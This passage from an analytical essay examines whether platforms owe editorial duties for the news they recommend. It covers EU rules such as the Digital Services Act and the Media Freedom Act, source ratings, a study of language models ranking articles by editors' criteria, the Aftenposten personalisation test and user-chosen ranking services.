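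But besides letting people talk, the platform picked out the story and showed it to 90,000 people who had not asked for it. A person can have a right to publish without having a right to a company's recommendation. The Knight essay, discussing the early hopes for the internet, argues that almost anyone can publish now but nobody is sure of being read, so gatekeepers have moved from deciding what people can publish to deciding what gets attention.

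That distinction protects less than it seems to. A nurse who correctly reports from inside a hospital that a ward is closing gains little from being able to publish if the software shows her post to nobody. If only established newspapers can confirm a story, the people whom newspapers used to ignore will lose most of what they gained. A duty to hold back unconfirmed claims would therefore need to include a quick way for outsiders to offer evidence. A platform that provided none would be rejecting stories as Mr. Gates did, but on a much larger scale.

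### Cooperative responsibility and the missing phone call

Helberger and colleagues argue that laws assign responsibility to one central actor, such as an editor. But platforms only partly control what happens on them, because users decide what to post, whom to follow and what to share. Helberger and colleagues propose to deal with this problem of many hands through "cooperative responsibility", in which platforms would answer for how they design their services, users would take an active part, and governments would set the framework.

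They suggest four steps. The parties first agree on the public values at stake, and then each accepts that it has a role in advancing them. Next they work out in public discussion how to do so. Finally, they turn the agreement into regulations, codes of conduct, terms of use and changes to the technology.

Agreeing on the value would be easy in the emergency ward case, since everyone wants reliable news about hospitals. The platform might add a button for the hospital to dispute the story, or show Daniel a notice that nobody had confirmed it. Daniel might learn to flag doubtful reports, and the government might bring everyone together and check that they kept their promises. These steps would all be useful, but none of them would involve calling the hospital to check the story.

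Helberger and colleagues concentrate on platforms, users and governments to keep the analysis simple, which leaves out news sites. They say they aim more to show how to reach a fair division of responsibility than to argue for particular tasks. That is reasonable for a general theory, but the scheme assigns definite tasks only if the parties' discussion succeeds, and until then each party can say it is waiting for the others.

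Their proposals are most specific where people already agree on what counts as doing the job well. For Uber, they suggest compulsory driver training, sufficient insurance and a fair minimum wage. For false news, they mostly recommend educating users and holding public discussions about what counts as harmful, partly because they think it is difficult or impossible to separate fake news from real news. They are right that a lot of comment and interpretation falls between the two. But whether an emergency ward is open is a question of fact, and they could have asked more of the parties in cases like that.

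The scheme would be stronger with a rule for when the parties have not agreed on who does what, because without one, sharing responsibility could easily reproduce the problem it is supposed to solve. Whoever publishes a claim as news would have to check it unless a named person had already done so, and whoever recommends it to strangers would have to answer for that choice. The parties could still hand a task to someone else, such as a fact-checker paid by a platform, but only if that person had accepted it.

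### Verifying, holding back and correcting

Much of the disagreement about "editorial duties" arises because the term covers three different duties: verifying every item before showing it, not amplifying claims that nobody has checked, and correcting false claims after spreading them. Someone can consistently reject the duty to verify everything and accept the other two.

| Duty for a platform | Arguments in its favour | Main difficulty |
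|---|---|---|
| Verify every item | The comparison with editors, and the company's profits | The number of posts, and the loss of open access |
| Avoid amplifying unchecked claims | The company's control over ranking, and Howard's argument about amplification | Deciding whose checking counts, and delaying true warnings |
| Correct what it has spread | Its part in causing the spread, its knowledge after a complaint, and its ability to reach the people who saw the claim | Establishing that the claim was false, and arriving late |

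The case for making platforms verify everything is weak. The main argument for it compares platforms with editors, and Whitney's objection applies fully. Profit can pay for some checking but can't make three million two-hour checks a day practical. Napoli and Caplan's history of cable regulation doesn't support the case either, since distributors never had this duty. The news site does have it, because it chose the story, presented it as news and could have settled the question with one call.

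A duty not to amplify unchecked claims is much easier to justify, at least when a false claim could seriously hurt someone. The duty follows from the company's control over its own recommendations and leaves people free to post. The Council of Europe's idea of matching responsibility to control also supports it. Applying the duty to low-stakes claims such as football gossip would waste effort.

Even so, this duty might not have kept the story about the ward out of people's feeds. The story came from a news site, and a platform could reasonably have assumed that the site had called the hospital. If a platform can never rely on publishers, it has to verify everything itself. The platform would have less excuse if the site had a record of publishing rumours and the platform had ignored it. Daniel has a milder version of the same duty, which is not to present a serious claim as fact when he has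 reason to think nobody has confirmed it.

The duty to correct has the widest support. Howard notes that a person who carelessly sends a boulder rolling towards someone has a stronger duty to save them than a passer-by does. The platform sent the story to 90,000 people, and once the hospital has shown that the ward is open, the platform can no longer say it didn't know. Only the platform has a record of whose feeds the story appeared in. The news site can correct its own page, and Daniel can tell his 20 friends, but neither can find the other people who saw it. People who oppose removing posts have little reason to object, since a correction adds information without deleting anything.

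A correction the next morning would have come too late for the neighbour with chest pains. The news site had a duty to call the hospital before the story went out.

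## Rules and designs that put editorial standards into ranking

Lawmakers and engineers have tried several options between having platforms store whatever people post and having them check every story as a newspaper should. These options differ mainly in who judges the quality of news, and hardly any make the platform verify it.

| Arrangement | Who judges quality | Who verifies stories | Who answers for mistakes | How it tends to fail |
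|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess risks | The platform, under a regulator's eye | Nobody in particular | The platform, for its system but not for one story | Vague duties, slow enforcement |
| Feed without profiling | Nobody | Nobody in particular | The author of each post | Few people may switch, and rumours remain |
| Protected media status | The outlet, by declaring its own standards | The outlet | The outlet, to a regulator or press council | Ordinary ranking is unaffected |
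| Prominence rules | A public authority | The broadcaster | The broadcaster | Political favouritism |
| Source ratings | A rating organisation | The publisher | The publisher | A good source makes a mistake |
| Ranking by editors' criteria | Editors, through a language model | The publisher | The publisher, for the story | A false story can be well written |
| A publisher's own recommender | The newsroom | The newsroom | The newsroom | It covers only that publisher's articles |
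| Ranking services users choose | Whoever runs the service | Nobody, unless the service does | Unsettled | People choose badly or not at all |

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 34 requires these companies to look for serious risks arising from the design of their services, including their algorithms, every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to the freedom and pluralism of the media. They also include harm to civic discourse and elections, according to the list reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce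 these risks.

The Act mostly lets companies choose the measures. One company might demote unconfirmed reports while another pays fact-checkers. Neither article mentions disinformation, although the Act's preamble gives it as an example and regulators now treat it as a major risk. A platform that recommended the false story about the emergency ward would not have broken these rules just because the story was false, but it might have if it had never examined how its ranking treats unconfirmed reports.

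Liberties and EPD, two European networks of civil society groups, complain that the companies' risk reports contain very little data on whether their measures work. Without such data, a regulator can't easily tell whether a company has reduced the spread of false news.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It first found a company in breach on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The fine covered X's blue tick, which the Commission considered misleading, and failings in advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7* reports that the Commission's inquiry into X's recommender systems continued.

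In 2026 the Commission turned to the feeds themselves, mainly because of their effects on health. It objected to the addictive design of TikTok in February and of Facebook and Instagram in July. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* adds that the Commission was still investigating whether Meta's recommender systems draw people into "rabbit holes". On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed does this by showing people who watch videos about sadness or body image more and more of the same, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

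The newest case, from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission notes in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments, so a company can evidently keep reporting a problem without solving it.

None of these findings concerns the accuracy or variety of news. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, likewise presents the risk rules as a key safeguard for children in its July report. The caution about news is understandable, because the Commission would look like a censor if it fined a platform for recommending the wrong stories. But because of that caution, nobody outside the companies knows what the duties require of a news feed, three years after they began to apply to the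 largest platforms.

### The choice of a feed without profiling

The Act also gives users some control. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains that platforms must describe the main parameters of their ranking in plain language, and that the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

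Meta offered a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram but made it hard to keep. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the apps returned to the profiled feed each time a user reopened them or moved between sections. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choices and make the option easy to find. The judges reasoned that a user who opens another section has not decided to return to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue".

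The judges had treated the case as urgent because of the Dutch election on 29 October, but Meta won a delay and changed the apps only on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of noncompliance at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only Dutch users.

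Turning off profiling does not by itself improve the news people see. In the experiments on chronological feeds, Facebook users saw more content from untrustworthy sources in 2020, while X users saw more from news organisations in 2023. A feed without profiling can also rank posts by popularity, and would then show a popular rumour to everyone. The rule usefully protects people's freedom to decide how a company uses their data, but it does not ensure that anyone verifies the news.

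Fabbri asks whether people will use the option. The Commission does not seem to know, since in August 2025 it was seeking outside experts to find out how often users change such settings. When the X experiment began, about a quarter of its participants were already using the chronological feed. That suggests a clearly visible choice can attract a sizeable minority, though people who join a study about X may pay more attention to its settings than most users do.

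### Notice before removal for the news media

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1083*, 2024) gives news organisations some protection from platforms. It requires very large platforms to let an outlet declare that it is a media service, discloses its ownership, and is editorially independent of governments, political parties and foreign states. The outlet must also accept oversight by a regulator or a widely recognised press self-regulation scheme, and declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated material without human review. A European newspaper that printed an unchecked AI reading list, as the *Chicago Sun-Times* did, could not honestly make that last declaration.

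Before a platform removes a declared outlet's story or shows it to fewer people for breaking the platform's own terms, it must give its reasons and allow the outlet 24 hours to reply. The deadline can be shorter in a crisis. The platform must also give priority to the outlet's complaints. If the platform keeps restricting the outlet's work without good grounds, the outlet can demand talks and ask a board of European media regulators for an opinion.

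Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), outlets tick boxes on a form and may attach evidence, but a platform should not reject a declaration for lack of evidence. Fact-checkers and other civil society groups can report declarations they believe are false, and the platform should then consult the regulator or press council. Public broadcasters, who stand to benefit, welcomed the guidelines as a useful tool in the EBU's *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026).

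If the news site that published the false story about the emergency ward had made such a declaration, a platform whose terms forbade dangerous falsehoods would have to give notice and wait up to a day before demoting the story. That would usually be too late to do much good. However, the notice rule does not apply when a platform acts to meet its duties to reduce systemic risks, so the platform could call the story a risk to public health and demote it at once. Companies that rarely use this exception let a declared outlet's false story spread for an extra day, but using it freely would leave the protection with little meaning.

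The protection also doesn't cover ordinary ranking. A newspaper's story may reach few people because the software predicts it will get few comments, and the newspaper gets no notice because the platform hasn't accused it of breaking any terms. Most outlets probably lose far more readers this way than through removals.

In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, Papaevangelou and van Drunen (2026) argue that the Media Freedom Act may entrench the power it was meant to limit, because it relies on platforms to carry out its procedures. They think the EU has underestimated the companies' material interests and trusted too much in fair procedure, and they want structural measures instead. Their criticism is convincing where the platform still decides, since it interprets its own terms and can act against an outlet even after hearing its reply. An outlet that objects can use mediation or an outside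 dispute body, but neither can impose a binding result. Still, an outlet is better off with 24 hours' notice than finding out after its story has been removed.

Others object to who gets the protection. When the law was still a draft, Damian Tambini of the London School of Economics warned that its wording favoured big professional media over amateurs. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, published a related warning that special status could make the media more dependent on public authorities. A commentary from the CMPF, a media research centre in Florence, defends requiring outside oversight as a way to keep out disinformation sites, but concedes that this excludes citizen journalists and campaign groups that do similar work. Under the Commission's guidelines, freelancers can qualify, but this helps only those who work as professionals.

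### Prominence on the television menu

Governments can also require companies to make certain news easy to find. EU law allows member states to ensure the prominence of audiovisual services "of general interest". *Reform of AVMSD* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, calls this provision vague and argues that lawmakers should reconsider which media deserve special protection on platforms, possibly including radio, podcasts and the press.

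Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, requires companies that make menus for smart televisions and similar devices to ensure that users can easily find the public broadcasters and the private services that contribute especially to the variety of opinion. The state media authorities choose those private services for three years at a time. Their criteria include how much political and regional news each service carries and how many trained staff produce it.

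These criteria reward organisations that employ people to check stories, without requiring the government to approve each bulletin. But a place on the television menu doesn't make the same broadcaster's posts more prominent on Instagram. The treaty instead forbids large social networks and search engines from discriminating unfairly against journalistic material, for example by departing from their published ranking criteria without good reason. A network that openly ranks all posts by predicted comments may comply even if it shows very little news.

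Extending prominence rules to social feeds would reach more people but also give more power to whoever draws up the list. German media authorities are independent of the government. In a country where the ruling party controls the regulator, the same rule could put propaganda at the top of every feed.

### Ratings of news sources

A platform can take its quality judgments from an organisation that rates publishers. NewsGuard has scored sites on nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 25 for openness, such as naming its owners and authors. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard developed under the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, focuses on how newsrooms work, and outside auditors can certify that an outlet follows it.

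Such ratings probably have more effect when platforms use them to rank news than when they show them as labels. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, cites research in which quality labels did not measurably improve people's news diets or reduce their misperceptions. In late 2020, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal quality scores for publishers, but it took other emergency measures at the same time, so the separate effect of the scores is unknown.

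*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Iizuka and colleagues on Japan's most popular news app. The experiment tested quality ratings more directly, using articles instead of publishers. Experts and a set of rules sorted articles by quality. Low-quality articles often drew many clicks, but people were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles to some of its users, the advertisements alongside led to more sales in every category except dating apps and cars. However, the app carried only news, so the articles did not compete with friends' posts.

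Quality scores can favour established outlets. CNTI points out that large publishers already have better access to platforms' staff and more money for digital expertise. A careful two-person local site may lack a written corrections policy, and an outside audit costs it a larger share of its budget. A platform can reduce the problem by treating an unrated source as unknown rather than bad, so that an accurate post from a nurse doesn't get the same penalty as a post from a known hoax site. But a hoax site can then change its name and start again with a clean record. Free or subsidised audits would help small publishers without creating that loophole.

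Ratings also can't prevent a reliable source from publishing an error. Suppose a highly rated newspaper gets one story in 200 seriously wrong, while a poor site gets one in ten wrong. A feed with 95 stories from the newspaper and five from the site would contain, on average, 0.475 wrong stories from the newspaper and 0.5 from the site. Almost half of the errors would come from the trusted source, and its rating would help them spread. As a platform gets better at excluding bad sources, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from good ones. A platform therefore also needs information about individual stories, such as a publisher's correction or a Community Note, and has to let it override the source's rating.

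Politicians may attack whoever does the rating. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon became chair of the American broadcasting regulator, wrote to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their use of NewsGuard, and accused them of taking part in a "censorship cartel". CNTI also worries that governments could define quality themselves. Platforms could use several independent ratings and publish the weights, so that no single rater decides what people see. In Europe, though, ranking by quality may count as the kind of control that makes a platform lose its hosting exemption.

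### The Public Service Algorithm

Editors can't read enough stories to rate each one instead of rating whole publishers. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested whether language models could apply editors' standards at a larger scale. Both work for the European Broadcasting Union, and the articles they used came from a project through which European public broadcasters share about 2,000 new stories a day.

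Senior editors from the broadcasters had developed four criteria. In-depth analysis means explaining important events with expert knowledge and facts. Diversity means covering under-reported communities and adding new voices. A story has cross-border relevance if it would interest people elsewhere in Europe, and it is forward-looking if it describes constructive approaches to common problems.

Mel and Noir picked 30 articles at random and used English translations that people had checked. They recruited 30 editors, of whom 27 took part, and some rated only a few articles. The editors worked from short definitions, while eight language models received longer instructions with examples, in a separate prompt for each criterion. Each model had to write out its reasoning before giving a score, partly so that journalists could assess it.

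The editors often disagreed. One gave the articles an average of 0.18 out of 5 for diversity, and another gave them 3.2. Mel and Noir calculated the reliability of the editors' average scores, where 1 would be perfect, and got 0.942 for depth, 0.891 for cross-border relevance, 0.791 for diversity and 0.747 for being forward-looking. An average of many editors' scores is much more reliable than one editor's score. If 20 editors contributed to each average, these figures would imply a reliability of about 0.45 for a single editor judging depth and 0.13 for one judging whether a story is forward-looking.

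They then compared each model's five best articles with the editors' five best. They also used a ranking score that gives more credit for putting good articles near the top:

sum of (editors' rating of the article ÷ log₂(position + 1))

The first article's rating counts in full, while the fifth's counts for about 39%. Dividing the sum of these weighted ratings by the sum for the ideal order gives a score between 0 and 1.

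| Model | Matches with the editors' top five | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM 2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

Mel and Noir give the best overlap as 75%, but their list shows four matches out of five, or 80%. Five articles picked at random from the 30 would include fewer than one match on average, and four or more about once in 1,100 tries. The best models' choices clearly reflected some of what the editors valued. But with only 30 articles, the order of the models means little, and the small Mistral model probably scored higher than the large one for reasons other than better editorial judgment. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

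The models learned to recognise good journalism among stories that newsrooms had already checked. The definition of depth mentions verifiable facts, but neither the editors nor the models had to verify any. A thoughtful analysis of why the emergency ward was closing, with quotations from health economists, could score highly even though the ward was open. Mel and Noir plan to let editors use score thresholds to choose stories. This seems sensible within a pool of checked articles but risky on an open platform. They have not yet tested how readers respond.

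### Measuring diversity

Engineers can also design a feed to show a range of material. The usual measure of variety is the average difference across all pairs of articles in a list. By this measure, a recipe and a football report are very different, while a government's and an opposition's accounts of the same budget may look similar because they share so many words.

In a paper on the data that news recommenders need, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) list several kinds of diversity, including topics, political viewpoints, styles, formats and the groups of readers a system serves. The right mix depends on what the news is for. One recommender might broaden each reader's interests, while another might make readers experts in a few subjects or show them opponents' views in a respectful tone.

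Most researchers lack the data to build such systems. Of 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, 98 used the same dataset, which records what people clicked on Microsoft's news site. It was published with a competition to predict clicks, which encourages researchers to improve only click prediction. A system that balances viewpoints needs articles labelled by viewpoint, and labelling thousands by hand is slow and expensive. One proposal is to use European law to give researchers regular access to better data.

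Diversity is a good aim for opinions but can do harm on questions of fact. A feed that shows both the rumour that the hospital ward had closed and the hospital's denial contains more viewpoints than one that shows only the denial. An editor would look for the other side of an argument about hospital funding, but would not give the false rumour equal space.

### A field test at Aftenposten

Publishers can put editorial standards into ranking more easily, because their newsrooms have already checked everything their software ranks. Holzleitner and colleagues tested this at *Aftenposten*, Norway's leading national newspaper. Its editors place the first four articles on the mobile front page and another three or four further down. Software fills up to 90% of the remaining places, but only from a pool that the editors choose. When journalists publish an article, they give it a news value, which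 affects its score.

Before the test, popularity made up 50% of an article's score, while recency, which includes the journalists' news value, and past clicks on the front page each made up 25%. In the personalised version, these three kept their proportions but fell to 80% of the total, and the remaining 20% came from a prediction of the reader's interests:

new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × personal score

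All scores run from 0 to 100, so personal taste can change the new score by at most 20 points. An article that led another by more than 25 points under the old system stays ahead for every reader, which means a major story can't disappear just because someone prefers sport.

In a 34-day test that began on 30 November 2023, the researchers randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to the old or the new ranking.

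| | Old ranking | 20% personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displayed articles that readers opened | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles displayed per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Articles opened per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Concentration of displayed articles in a few sections (0 is even) | 0.650 | 0.615 |

The rise in the first row came mostly from readers scrolling past fewer articles. They opened only 1.2% more. Personalisation saved them some effort and spread the articles they saw slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections, contrary to the common fear that it narrows people's reading. However, articles from different sections don't necessarily offer different opinions. *Aftenposten* kept the new system. Three of the six researchers work for the newspaper's owner, and the figures exclude articles that editors placed by hand or that nobody clicked.

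In an earlier test that Holzleitner and colleagues also describe, a Dutch financial newspaper gave about 1,100 readers recommendations for ten days. Giving more weight to fresh news made the recommendations more varied without making them noticeably less relevant. Both newspapers could pursue editorial aims without losing readers' interest, but neither test measured whether readers ended up better informed.

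Editors can supervise such software only if they understand it. In *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026) built a recommender whose rules they could extract in ordinary logic, such as combinations of an article's age and subject. On past data from a Danish tabloid, it predicted clicks better than the methods they compared it with. At a middle level of detail, the rule for their main version contained about 91 uses of "and", "or" and "not", and few editors would have time to read it on deadline. Another version was nearly as accurate with about 13. An editor could read that rule and object to it, though it still predicts clicks rather than whether an article deserves attention.

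### Letting users choose who ranks

In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed separating ranking from the platform. Under this plan, usually called middleware, the platform would keep the posts and the accounts, and users would choose an outside service to rank what they see. A newspaper, a university or a church could run such a service. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has let people build and share their own feeds since 2023, so a user can follow a feed that contains only posts from news organisations.

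Middleware would address the complaint that one company decides what a whole country reads, and a service with an established reputation could set stricter standards than a platform would risk. But the service would need money and staff to verify anything, and many of the feeds people share are hobby projects. If a service recommended the story about the ward, the neighbour could fairly ask whether the service, the platform or the news site was responsible for it, and no law yet settles this clearly.

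Users may also choose poor rankings. The people most inclined to believe a rumour may pick a service that specialises in rumours, and CNTI asks whether anyone should compel the public to see news it doesn't want. In a free society the answer is mostly no, just as nobody has to buy a serious newspaper. A bad choice also does less damage if millions of other people have chosen differently. Most people will probably keep the default, so a bad default would affect far more people and should be held to higher standards than the alternatives.

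A platform can keep the duty to correct errors whichever ranking a user picks. If Daniel had chosen a feed that ranks his friends' warnings above newspaper reports, the platform could still send him the hospital's denial.
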